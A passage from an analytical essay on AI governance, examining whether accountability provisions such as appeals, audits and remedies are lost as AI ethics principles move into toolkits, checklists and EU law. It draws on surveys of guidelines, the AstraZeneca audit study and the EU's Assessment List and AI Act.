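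Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions because they encourage box-ticking, and suggest asking designers to describe their process. That helps, but an open question can still produce a vague answer unless it requires specific facts. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, found this weakness in American military guidance, which includes questions without criteria for answering them.

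| What the yes/no item lost | What a "yes" can hide | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Complaints wait indefinitely. | State the maximum number of days from challenge to decision. |
| Reviewer | The team that built the system judges its own work. | Name the post that reviews challenges and show that its holder had no part in the original decision. |
| Power to change the outcome | Staff can only pass comments to the developers. | Attach the rule that allows the reviewer to reverse the decision. |
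| Remedy | The applicant gets an apology and keeps the bad record. | State how the organisation will correct the decision and compensate for losses. |

Blanchard and colleagues use a list, taken from Novelli and co-authors, of seven features that any accountability arrangement should specify: the purpose, the conduct in question, who must answer, to whom, by what standard, through what process and with what consequences. To satisfy that list, the rewritten item still needs two more lines to specify which decisions people can challenge and what test the reviewer applies. A third line could require last year's figures for challenges received, answered on time and upheld, so that an auditor could check whether the procedure works.

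None of this took unusual skill, and the elements are not new. Since the 1970s, American law has given credit card holders a procedure for disputing charges, with deadlines for the card issuer to respond. So if a decision that one identifiable organisation makes about one person has no appeal, the reason cannot be that an appeal is hard to word.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, is a real example of a weak accountability requirement. As Kaminski notes, it would have required companies to report in their impact assessments whether they let people contest or appeal a decision, but it would not have required them to allow either. The drafters had evidently thought of appeals and could have written the stronger duty. They may have left it out because they expected it to fail in Congress, or because they were following the usual form of an impact assessment.

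A defender of the difficulty view can reply that the hard part is carrying out the item, because somebody has to employ the reviewer, pay the compensation and notice if the bank's answers are false. That is true, and it is why the applicant cannot enforce even the rewritten checklist. But much of the difficulty is expense, which would fall on the same organisations that critics suspect of weakening accountability on purpose.

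When no single organisation controls a decision, expense is not the only obstacle to accountability. A company that sells a general model to 500 banks cannot appoint a reviewer with authority over their loans. It can only require an appeals procedure in its contracts and supply the records a reviewer would need. If difficulty is the main reason accountability weakens, appeals should be missing most often from tools written for companies like this one, and much less often from tools written for the banks.

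## The view that accountability changes form or outlasts other principles

Both explanations assume that accountability weakens and disagree only about why. Sceptics question that assumption. They make three separate claims, that accountability has moved into other texts, that other principles fare worse, and that accountability should come later than the rules it enforces. The first and last claims conflict when applied to the same duty. For example, someone who holds that the law already makes a bank answer for its loan decisions can't also hold that it is too early for such a duty.

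### Duties that move to another text

A bank that promises accountability in its AI principles may leave it out of its developers' toolkit because other people are now responsible for it. A named officer oversees compliance, the software team keeps logs, the legal department files incident reports, and courts decide who pays for harm. In that case, the toolkit is the wrong place for a researcher to look for an appeals process.

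Privacy laws can impose accountability duties without naming the principle, so counting uses of the word "accountability" can miss them. *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026) finds that the GDPR and Brazil's privacy law both contain an accountability principle, while India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act does not explicitly mention one. Yet the Indian act includes duties on safeguards, data breaches and audits, according to the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which dates the act's commencement to May 2027.

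A duty should count as moved only if the sceptic can name the text that now contains it, and an internal duty cannot replace an outside forum. Some of the bank's duties pass this test. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability mechanisms for applications built on language models, locates event logging in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act and serious-incident reporting in Article 73. The European Commission issued a draft form for these reports in 2025 (cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The reports go to a regulator, which is a forum outside the bank. But Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. A discriminatory refusal might qualify, but a refusal caused by someone else's missed payment probably would not.

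The named officer fails the test because the officer answers to the bank, not to the applicant. The log lets auditors examine the bank but doesn't give the applicant a review. Of the texts named, the GDPR's right to contest helps the applicant most, but it covers only certain fully automated decisions. To get compensation, she would need a liability law, European or otherwise, that covers the loss of a loan.

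A written duty can also have little effect. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used keywords and database fields to code public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. They found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73. This doesn't prove that companies broke the law, because many of the incidents happened before the duty applied and a company can report to a regulator without the press hearing of it.

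The study's figures on who discovered the problem are more useful. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators found 95% of the incidents, while the organisations' own monitoring found only 24. The database probably misses many problems that companies fixed quietly, but it still contains hundreds of failures that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that incidents found internally were about 17 times as likely to show compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, but this comparison is partly circular because their measure of compliance included how the incident was detected.

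Researchers could test the claim that accountability moves by collecting toolkits that omit appeals and listing every law, standard and contract that binds the toolkits' users. If most of those users had no duty under any of these texts to offer an appeal, the omission would matter. Those who say accountability moves should have to name the text they expect to contain that duty before the search begins, since otherwise they can always suggest one more place to look.

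### The audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own AI principles. Their study, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, shows how an ethical promise can turn into ordinary corporate work.

AstraZeneca published those principles in November 2020. Under "accountable," it promised to govern systems in proportion to their risk and to use testing and procedures to anticipate harm. Neither promise mentions anyone outside the company who could demand an explanation, so hiring an outside auditor was a gain in accountability compared with what the principles promised.

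The audit took 14 weeks at the end of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and a large professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, carried it out. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI in general and then examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed staff and read sample documents but did not test any models or inspect code or data. Even this fairly light audit took around 2,000 hours of work.

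Mökander and Floridi sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. They saw AstraZeneca struggle to decide which systems its principles covered. One manager said the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled for a list of examples, which excluded routine statistical tests but included automated ones that assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. Because this approach made it hard to compile an inventory of AI systems, the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. That is a serious weakness in an audit, though the study reports no sign that anyone exploited it.

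Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. One participant admitted not knowing what data was behind a supplier's system and said that attempts to get access to it had failed. Some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained the principles.

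Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties "mirror classical governance challenges". A company introducing a new safety policy would face most of the same problems: deciding what the policy covers, getting independent departments to apply it consistently, informing its staff and binding its suppliers. One interviewee asked what the exercise had to do with AI. The design of the audit partly explains their conclusion, because auditors who never examine a model are unlikely to run into technical difficulties.

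Sceptics can point out that accountability became a task for internal auditors, managers and purchasing staff, and that the approaching audit got managers talking to their teams about the principles. But although an independent firm did the checking, the audit was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, so the company was still judging its own conduct. The study did not measure whether the audit changed any AI system.

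In the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) concludes that ethics-based audits can help organisations reduce some ethical risks but have significant conceptual, technical and institutional limitations. Mökander also warns that, without established practices, a claim to have been audited may create a false sense of security. AstraZeneca funded the doctorate through the University of Oxford, which is a reason for some caution, although the findings are not especially flattering.

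### Mature records, immature remedies

If accountability is changing form, it matters which parts have working replacements. The review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, dated August 2026, covers 122 studies and 12 laws, standards and other official documents. It rates how mature each accountability mechanism is and groups the mechanisms by their distance from the model. In one of its running examples, a bank employee reads a credit memo written by a language model. The table applies the review's ratings to the case of an applicant refused credit on the basis of such a memo.

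| Mechanism | Maturity | What the applicant could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the model and its data | High | Background on the model, but nothing about her file |
| Logs | High | Evidence of how the system produced the memo |
| Retrieval of source documents for the model to rely on | High | A memo that someone can check against the bank's lending policy |
| Filters and estimates of the model's uncertainty | Medium | A warning to the employee that the memo may be wrong |
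| A full record attached to each output, including model version, prompt and sources | Emerging | The exact basis of the memo about her |
| Human review with power to overrule | Medium, tested mostly in simulations | A person who can reject the memo |
| Committees, internal audits and incident response | Medium, with little evaluation specific to AI | Pressure to fix the system, but no ruling on her case |

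Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the maturity of mechanisms falls steadily with distance from the model. Their ratings do not fully fit this pattern, since full output records are close to the model but among the least mature mechanisms. Still, everything they rate as highly mature is a document, a log or a technical control close to the model. The five main mechanisms in the most distant group, which they call "governance and redress", are assigned roles, committees, internal testing, incident response and management systems. None of these is an appeal or a compensation scheme. The studies also discuss enforcement and redress less often than any other aspect of accountability.

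This supports part of the sceptics' case. Record-keeping has moved from ethical promises into working tools, but the review offers much less evidence that remedies have. However, the ratings describe how established a mechanism is, not whether it works, and the reviewers found that researchers had tested almost everything under favourable conditions. A sceptic could also reply that banks handled complaints long before language models existed, so a shortage of research on AI appeals doesn't prove that appeals are scarce.

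### Principles that are rarer to begin with

Sustainability, solidarity and human dignity seem more neglected than accountability. Jobin and co-authors surveyed 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, 17% included sustainability, 15% dignity and 7% solidarity. By contrast, accountability was among the three most prominent principles in a 2022 study of 70 guidelines described in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025).

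Sustainability and solidarity may weaken before accountability because they are harder to write into tools. Developers can at least use logs to support accountability, but *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for evaluating AI's effects on sustainability. Testing a loan model for solidarity would be harder still.

But a principle can be rare without having weakened. Suppose that 70 of 100 organisations promise accountability and 17 promise sustainability. Later, 35 of their toolkits still cover accountability and 15 still cover sustainability. Accountability appears in more than twice as many toolkits, yet half of the organisations that promised it have dropped it, compared with 2 of the 17 that promised sustainability. Real counts can mislead in the same way. Quttainah (2026), in *Strategic Governance Tools for AI in Digital Health*, found accountability in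 70% of 46 tools and environmental sustainability in 17%. Those percentages cannot show which principle lost more unless we also know what each tool's authors had promised.

External accountability can also be lost even when the overall count for accountability is high. *Putting AI ethics to work* (Dotan, 2021) summarises a survey of AI ethics tools that found a lack of tools for external auditing. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) includes sustainability among its six key areas, but not accountability. Certification can itself hold companies to account through audits, but it doesn't give a refused applicant anyone to appeal to.

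The claim that other principles fare worse would be wrong if audits and appeals weakened before requirements on sustainability, dignity or solidarity in most chains of documents that began with both kinds of provision. Otherwise, accountability is not the first principle to weaken, though it may still be weak.

### Settling the rules first

Lechterman holds that the main purpose of accountability is to check compliance with settled principles. If so, an auditor has little to check until a standard is settled. One of the chapter's examples is a credit-rating algorithm designed to widen access to credit and reduce defaults. It may do both and still treat certain people unfairly. Whether it passes a fairness audit then depends on whether the auditor judges intentions, results or the treatment of individuals.

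Acting too early causes other problems. Lechterman points out that when many standards compete, companies can choose the one that burdens them least. Accountability can also serve bad rules, since officials who carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, perfectly accountable. AstraZeneca had a milder version of the problem because compliance was hard to verify while staff disagreed about which systems the principles covered.

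Lechterman does not conclude that accountability should wait, however. Records and impact assessments help people discover problems and refine the standards, and some wrongs, such as violations of basic human rights, are already clear enough to act on. Lechterman calls the lack of appeal and redress "a glaring source of injustice". The AstraZeneca audit also helped clarify the rules it was meant to check. Mökander and Floridi found that the audit was most fruitful when employees and auditors discussed how to measure a system's properties, which made them question their assumptions about fairness and transparency.

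The argument for waiting therefore works best for audits of disputed principles. It is a weak reason to delay appeals from applicants refused over someone else's missed payment, because nobody disputes that a bank should judge an applicant on her own record. It is an even weaker reason to delay record-keeping, because if a bank starts keeping logs only after lawmakers agree on a definition of fairness, nobody will be able to examine the refusals it made before then.

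The claim would be bad advice if audits and appeals introduced under unsettled rules regularly corrected mistakes or helped settle the rules. It would also fail to explain missing appeals if lawmakers had settled the underlying rules long ago and appeals still had not followed. Lending is a good place to test that explanation, because many countries banned discrimination in lending well before banks used AI to make the decisions.

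## What principles, checklists and toolkits include and leave out

Leaving an appeals process out of a toolkit counts as a loss only if someone had promised one. Established lending rules don't show what a bank, ministry or professional body committed to when it published its AI principles, so the comparison has to start with those documents and what they list under accountability.

### Thirty-six sets of principles

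*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) coded 36 prominent sets of AI principles by theme and by what each set called for under that theme. Nearly all included accountability as a theme, but far fewer asked for anything that would make an organisation answer to somebody.

| What the document contains | Share | Documents out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| An accountability theme of any kind | 97% | 35 |
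| A call for evaluation or audit | 47% | 17 |
| A call for legal liability | 31% | 11 |
| A call for a way to appeal | 22% | 8 |
| A call for a monitoring body | 17% | 6 |
| A call for remedy | 11% | 4 |

Even the second row overstates accountability, since an evaluation can be a test that a company runs on itself. The applicant who was refused because of someone else's missed payment would find a promise of remedy in four of these documents and no means of appeal in 28.

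Part of the loss therefore occurs before anyone writes a checklist. If all 36 issuers published toolkits that included everything in their principles, only four of the toolkits would provide for remedy. A reviewer who compared those four with the 35 documents that have an accountability theme would wrongly conclude that 31 organisations had dropped remedy when they turned their principles into toolkits.

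The difficulty of writing appeals into tools doesn't easily explain these early omissions, because a statement of principles has no boxes to tick and no developer who must answer before launch. It can call for appeals in one line, as eight documents did. Self-interest better explains why the others didn't, at least where companies wrote them. But space was also limited in a short document, and the writers may have regarded appeals and compensation as matters for the law.

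The figures also don't show that accountability has less substance than other principles, because a broad heading is always at least as common as any one of its parts. A fair comparison would match appeals with an equally specific part of another principle, such as a right to have personal data deleted.

### The same promise under another heading

Accountability looks less universal in Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's 2019 survey of 84 AI guidelines, for which they searched until April 2019. They found responsibility, which they defined to include accountability and liability, in 60 of the documents (71%). The same number mentioned avoiding harm, while 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice and fairness, and 47 privacy.

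Some of the difference between 71% and 97% comes from how the researchers categorized the documents' contents. Fjeld and colleagues counted appeals and remedies as accountability. Jobin and colleagues put "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, and discussed audits under transparency, fairness and the prevention of harm. A guideline that included a right to appeal but never mentioned responsibility would count toward accountability in Fjeld's survey and toward fairness in Jobin's.

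Jobin and colleagues cite six documents for a way to appeal or challenge decisions, seven for redress and two for remedy. In total, 14 different documents, or one in six, are cited for at least one of these specific promises. This count is rough because the references may be examples and not a full list, so the true number could be higher. Still, it is close to the figures from Fjeld and colleagues, which suggests that both surveys found the same shortage.

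Jobin and colleagues report that the 60 documents that do mention responsibility "rarely defined" it or accountability. The guidelines name different parties as answerable for what AI does, including developers, designers, institutions and a whole industry. They also differ on whether an AI system could itself be held accountable in the way a person is. A document that leaves these terms undefined may not identify the actor in Bovens's definition, let alone the forum. But the same survey found privacy often undefined, beneficence rarely defined and dignity hardly defined at all, so accountability is not unusual in being vague.

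One of its findings does support the view that interests shape what the documents recommend. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups to propose audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18, so both groups were large enough to matter. The pattern could also be innocent, because people tend to recommend the kind of work they already do, and data protection offices inspect organisations while technology companies write software.

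*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) examined a smaller set of 22 guidelines and found gaps in the subjects they covered. According to a summary in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), very few of the guidelines dealt with the political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda and election fraud, and artificial general intelligence was missing from the discussion.

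### Tools that organisations apply to themselves

Ayling and Chapman, whose survey Dotan summarised, collected 169 documents on AI ethics between May 2019 and December 2020 and discarded those that offered no practical way to apply a principle. That left 39 tools, about half of them published in 2020. The tools include the internal audit method of Raji and colleagues, datasheets, model cards, IBM's software for detecting bias and the EU expert group's self-assessment list.

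Ayling and Chapman classed 16 of the 39 tools in their sample as impact assessments, 16 as audits and 7 as technical or design tools. They also checked whether each tool was for internal use only, and found some external element in 5 of the 39, or 13%. In one place they give this as 5 of 35, probably because they mistook the number of internal tools for the total. Their coding table marks 35 tools as internal and 5 as external, which adds up to 40, so at least one tool must have both marks.

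Even that overstates how much outside checking there was. Only the standards from the IEEE, one of the professional associations that Mittelstadt discusses, required external verification. The external group also included public registers, such as a database of AI incidents. Registers give outsiders useful information, but nobody has to respond to what outsiders find in them.

Fjeld and colleagues found that about 47% of principle documents called for evaluation or audit. By comparison, 41% of the tools were audits. Different authors compiled the two samples, so the small drop means little. Auditing clearly survived the move from principles to tools, but it seems to have become something that organisations do to themselves. Many principle documents had never specified an outside auditor, so self-auditing may still be consistent with them.

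The study compares AI tools with older practice in environmental auditing and other fields. Environmental impact assessments commonly involve the public and publish the results, and financial audits follow agreed standards and use outside auditors. The AI tools mostly adopted the paperwork of impact assessment without the outside scrutiny. All 16 AI impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, but only five had any process for other people to take part, and one used an expert committee. Users or customers had a role in only two of the 39 tools.

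Sustainability did no better in the same sample. Five tools involved external checking, but none included a life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up the energy and materials that a product consumes. Ayling and Chapman single out the lack of life-cycle assessments as an omission, though a tool could deal with energy use in some simpler way.

In the survey's coding table, 14 of the 39 tools come wholly or partly from the private sector. Since 34 tools had no external element, at least 20 of those had no company among their authors. Universities, charities and public bodies, which have less to lose than companies, were writing self-assessments too. This is evidence against company self-interest as the main cause, although Ayling and Chapman warn that academic and corporate research are difficult to separate, because researchers move between the two and companies fund university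 work.

A plainer explanation is that there was nobody to send the results to. The tools appeared before any law made specifically for AI, so their designers had no regulator to name. Ayling and Chapman describe the tools as voluntary self-regulation, and call for external verification and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain redress. Their coding scheme had a category for external checks but none for appeals, so we cannot tell from their numbers how many of the 39 tools let affected people challenge a decision.

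### Fifteen principles without a tool

Tidjon and Khomh come closer to a direct comparison because they examined principles and tools together. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100, published between 2016 and 2022. From these they extracted principles stated in 29 countries and 121 "implementations" from 14 countries. The implementations included 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws, 16 algorithmic assessments and 6 checklists, as well as standards, governance documents and training courses.

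The paper found 11 principles across most continents, and accountability was one of them. Contestability was much rarer, and in Oceania only Australia included it. The paper reported no tools for either principle. On its face, this is the best evidence so far that accountability is adopted as a principle but not carried into practice.

But their list of principles without tools has 13 other entries, including responsibility, traceability, justice, equity, reliability, autonomy, inclusiveness and sustainability. It also includes transparency, which they considered only partly covered. Fairness, explainability, security and privacy got software, but accountability was one of many principles that did not, so on this evidence it did not weaken before other principles.

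The finding that accountability had no tools is also too strong, because the same paper's inventory lists some. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, published an *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit*. San Francisco's toolkit for city algorithms has a step for rating "accountability risk". One of the software packages, FAT Forensics, is described as evaluating fairness, accountability and transparency. Tidjon and Khomh seem to have based the claim on their list of software, where it is more believable. About half of the 28 packages deal with bias or fairness, and at least six explain or interpret a model's results. None of them, as described, gives a refused applicant someone to complain to, and it is not obvious how software could.

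Another AI Now tool, an impact assessment for public agencies, shows that a written procedure can do more. It has five stages. The agency reviews a system before acquiring it, then discloses what the system is and what harm it might do. A public comment period follows, then a "due process challenge period" in which the public can contest the agency's process. The agency later has to renew the assessment. The procedure doesn't let an individual appeal a particular decision, but it specifies who must act and gives outsiders a set time to respond.

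The AI Now procedure fits the prediction that accountability is easier to write down when one organisation controls the decision, as an agency does with a system it buys for its own use. AI Now also would not have to deal with those challenges itself, so it had no self-interested reason to leave them out.

Tidjon and Khomh offer causes that support both rival views. They say that most people who build tools have technical backgrounds, that human values are hard to translate into designs, and that there are few measures for principles other than fairness, privacy and robustness. These causes seem to point to difficulty. They also say that industry money steers university research towards what the funders need, which supports the other view. Their study does not test any of these causes and could not easily have done so, because it records what exists and not how it came about.

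### Whose job it is

Explanations based on difficulty or interest leave out whom a toolkit's designers imagine using it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong and colleagues, 2023) examines this question through a close reading of 27 AI ethics toolkits. It found a mismatch between the ethical work the toolkits called for and the help they gave with it. In particular, the toolkits offered little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation.

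A developer at the lender might work through such a toolkit and conclude that refused applicants need an appeal. She can't hire a reviewer or authorise compensation, so she has to persuade a manager who has a budget and a launch date, and the toolkit doesn't explain how. *Minimum Viable Ethics* described the same predicament among ethics staff at technology companies. Even a well-meant toolkit that mentions appeals can therefore fail to produce any, because the person using it can't authorise them.

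Outside auditors have a different problem. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 435 audit tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate systems, but few help them discover harm to people before an evaluation or press for change after it.

In the loan case, an auditor could easily find software that compares refusal rates for men and women, but it would not detect the mix-up over names unless someone already suspected it. To learn of the mix-up, the auditor would need a way to gather complaints from applicants who don't know one another. To get the bank to act, she would need a regulator, a journalist or a lawyer. There are many tools for testing a system, but few for discovering problems or getting institutions to act on them, which are the stages where the affected people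 are.

### The OECD's catalogue

A much larger collection gives a different ranking. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for putting its AI principles into practice. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, analysed all 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools addressed explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability.

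Papademas and colleagues don't list accountability among the common objectives or the scarce ones, which leaves its rank unclear but doesn't suggest that it is at the bottom. They do list security and explainability as scarce, and both were among the 11 principles that Tidjon and Khomh found across most continents. If a shortage of tools proves that a widely promised principle has weakened, then security and explainability have weakened as well.

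The OECD's description of the catalogue is a small example of a principle being dropped from one text to the next. The OECD's AI principles fall into five groups: growth, sustainability and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* opens by saying that the tools help people build systems that respect human rights and are "fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe". That list omits accountability and sustainability, as does a nearly identical list in a later sentence about metrics.

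An introductory sentence is weak evidence, particularly since the expert group behind the catalogue's categories has "accountability" in its name. But if accountability is not a property of software, as Cooper and colleagues argue, it does not fit naturally in a list of the qualities of a good system. That argument does not explain the omission of sustainability, because engineers can measure how much electricity a system uses.

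The 938 tools include 24 trust marks or quality marks, which certify that a system or an organisation meets certain criteria. Papademas and colleagues found that most of these marks focus on testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, which is when an audit would happen. But the marks' intended users were mainly data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom policymakers or the public sector. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks to police themselves.

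The data don't fully support that conclusion. A mark's criteria can be written for the developers who have to meet them, while an independent certifier decides who gets the mark. To tell whether the 24 marks amount to third-party audits, one would need to know who awards each mark, who pays, and whether anyone has ever failed.

### How labels and selection change the counts

The surveys disagree partly because they sort the same things differently. For example, if a charity published an appeals kit for lenders, with a form, a deadline, a log of decisions and a rule letting the reviewer overrule the system, each survey would probably treat it in its own way.

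| Survey | Where the appeals kit would probably go |
|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | Accountability |
| Jobin and colleagues | Justice and fairness |
| Ayling and Chapman | No category for appeals, and no external mark unless outsiders check the results |
| Tidjon and Khomh | Contestability, but outside the list of software |
| OECD catalogue | Whatever objectives its label gives it |

The log in the kit could count as a tool for either transparency or accountability. Papademas and colleagues give the documentation of data and decisions as an example of a transparency tool, but auditors need those records too, so some of the catalogue's many transparency tools also support accountability. Reviewers who count such records as accountability will find much more of it than those who require a forum with the power to impose consequences, who will find very little. This is probably why Quttainah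 could report accountability in most health tools while Tidjon and Khomh reported no tools for it at all.

The same problem affects explainability as well as accountability. Few tools in the OECD's catalogue address it, yet Tidjon and Khomh easily found software for it. The catalogue treats transparency and explainability as separate objectives, and a package that shows how a model works could reasonably go under either.

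The choice of which documents to sample matters as much as the choice of labels. Ayling and Chapman left out legislation, which was sensible in a survey of tools, but they also left out material on traditional data protection and privacy. Their survey could therefore have excluded a guide that helped a bank handle challenges under the GDPR, and so missed a duty that had moved to another text.

The OECD's method, by contrast, favours software. The OECD accepts submissions from anyone and vets them, but it also automatically collects popular projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It uses ChatGPT to label these projects by principle, and people then review the labels. It describes the cut-off in one place as the top 1% of projects by popularity, and in another as the top 10% for each principle. Under the second rule, if GitHub had 1,000 projects on fairness and 50 on accountability,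 the catalogue would include 100 fairness projects and 5 accountability projects. Those numbers would reflect what programmers like to build in public. A complaints procedure has no code to share, so it would enter the catalogue only if somebody submitted it.

Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the OECD's choices. They used its labels without recoding the tools, and they present their results as a map of one collection. None of the surveys counted how many organisations use each tool, so a bias-testing package that thousands of programmers have copied counts the same as an unused checklist.

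Surveys of organisations could fill part of that gap. Australia's Responsible AI Index scores organisations principle by principle, so the same respondents supply the figures for accountability and for fairness. Australia's principles suit this kind of survey because they list contestability separately from accountability. A company that had appointed a responsible executive but offered no appeal could score well on accountability and badly on contestability, a difference that a combined score would hide. However, organisations report on themselves in these surveys, and a manager who sincerely believes that a contact form on the website lets customers challenge a decision may overstate the company's contestability.

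### What the counts show about order

Taken as a single principle, accountability does not appear to be the first to weaken. It is among the most common principles in the documents, and there are many tools for records, testing and internal audit. The one survey that examined both principles and tools reported the same gap for 15 principles, including accountability. Sustainability is more likely to be the principle with the least tool support, since three of the surveys found tools for it missing or scarce, but few documents included it to begin with.

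The parts of accountability that involve outsiders look much weaker than the rest. External checks appeared in 13% of the tools that Ayling and Chapman examined, and the real figure for verification was lower. Appeals and remedies are rare in both principle documents and toolkits, so their absence from toolkits mostly continues an earlier omission. The critics are right about what is missing, but they have less evidence that it was lost in the move from principles to toolkits.

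The evidence on causes is mixed. Most principle documents did not ask for an appeal, which counts against difficulty as the cause because an appeal is easy to promise. Universities and charities also wrote self-assessments, which counts against company self-interest. Like the companies, they had no outside body that had to receive the results, and they tended to write for developers. Those two conditions would lead anyone to produce tools without a forum, but they cannot explain why most principle documents left out appeals.

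None of these surveys tracked the same organisations from their principles to their tools, which is necessary to show which principle weakens first. Such a comparison would not be hard, because IBM, Microsoft, the IEEE and Dubai's smart-city office all issued principles that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and all four also published tools or standards that the later surveys covered. IBM released one toolkit for detecting bias, one for explaining models and one for recording facts about them. As Tidjon and Khomh describe these toolkits, none gives affected people a role. Showing that IBM dropped such a role first would require checking whether its principles had offered affected people an appeal, and whether a fairness or privacy promise in the same document disappeared sooner.

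## From the EU's ethics guidelines to its law and technical standards

Unlike those surveys, the European Union's documents let readers follow one set of principles from an ethics text into a checklist, a law and technical standards. In April 2019 the 52-member expert group in which Metzinger sat, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), published guidelines with seven requirements, one of them accountability. The later checklist has the same seven headings, and the preamble to the AI Act lists them again. We can therefore compare what happened to audits and redress at each step with what happened to fairness, robustness and environmental protection.

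### From compensation to "adequate redress"

At first the group thought of accountability mostly as making amends. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (AI HLEG, 2018) listed mechanisms ranging from monetary compensation to finding fault and reconciling the parties without payment. The group reasoned that money might settle a wrongly refused medical claim, but that a victim of discrimination might care at least as much about an explanation and an apology.

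The final guidelines no longer mentioned money under accountability, but they covered much more. Developers were to let others assess their algorithms, data and design processes, and to allow independent audits of any system that affected fundamental rights. They were also to identify and report harmful effects, and whistle-blowers, NGOs and trade unions that raised concerns were to be protected. If two requirements conflicted, someone had to document the trade-off and answer for it. People who were unjustly harmed were to have accessible ways to get adequate redress, a promise that also appears in the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page.

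So the group became vaguer about compensation and more specific about audits and reporting. The result is a usable but modest baseline. It promises redress without naming anyone to decide claims, and no company had to follow it.

### The question that disappeared

The guidelines came with a pilot checklist for developers. More than 350 stakeholders helped test it through a survey, interviews and an online forum, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group published the final version in July 2020.

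The pilot had two questions about redress: whether the developer had adequate mechanisms for redress if any harm occurred, and whether the developer told users and third parties about them. The published self-assessment had only one. According to Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), developers whose applications could adversely affect individuals had to consider whether they had "redress by design mechanisms". The dropped question about telling people was arguably more useful to the refused loan applicant, who cannot use a procedure she has never heard of.

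The final list also dropped the separate heading for redress, reducing the pilot's four headings under accountability to two, auditability and risk management. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopted these two as its own classification. The final list did broaden the question on independent audits, however, from systems affecting fundamental rights to every system.

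Fairness and robustness lost nothing comparable in the revision. The final list still includes questions about a strategy against bias and a channel for reporting it. Environmental protection was weakened, because the question about measuring a system's environmental impact now began with "Where possible". At this step, then, redress weakened at the same time as sustainability and before fairness and robustness. However, these are changes of a few words in a voluntary checklist, and the two versions don't show who wanted them.

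An early trial of the final list shows how easily a developer could set aside the remaining question, on redress. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They imagined a company supplying the system to a car maker, and marked the redress question as not applicable because the driver remains ultimately responsible for the car. Yet their safety analysis had found that the main hazard was braking for pedestrians who weren't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. The driver would have done nothing wrong, and anyone hurt in the crash would have good reason to seek redress from the companies that built the system.

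Borg and colleagues also found most of the accountability section redundant. They recommended moving the audit questions to the transparency section and three others to safety, and renaming the rest of risk management "Ethics and Process Management". This is sensible editing advice, and the researchers had no real company to protect, but the changes would have left redress under a heading about how a company manages itself.

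Fairness was easier for them to act on because the imaginary company could check its model with IBM's bias-detection software and adopt a written definition of fairness. Environmental and social well-being did worst, because they set aside every question in that section as too broad for a supplier. The trial fits the difficulty view fairly well, since that view predicts that a supplier that never deals with drivers or pedestrians would give them no way to appeal.

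### Seven principles and six explanations

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its recitals, the numbered passages that give the reasons for a law, are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 27*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven of the expert group's principles. It explains what six of them mean, from human oversight to social and environmental well-being, but does not explain accountability.

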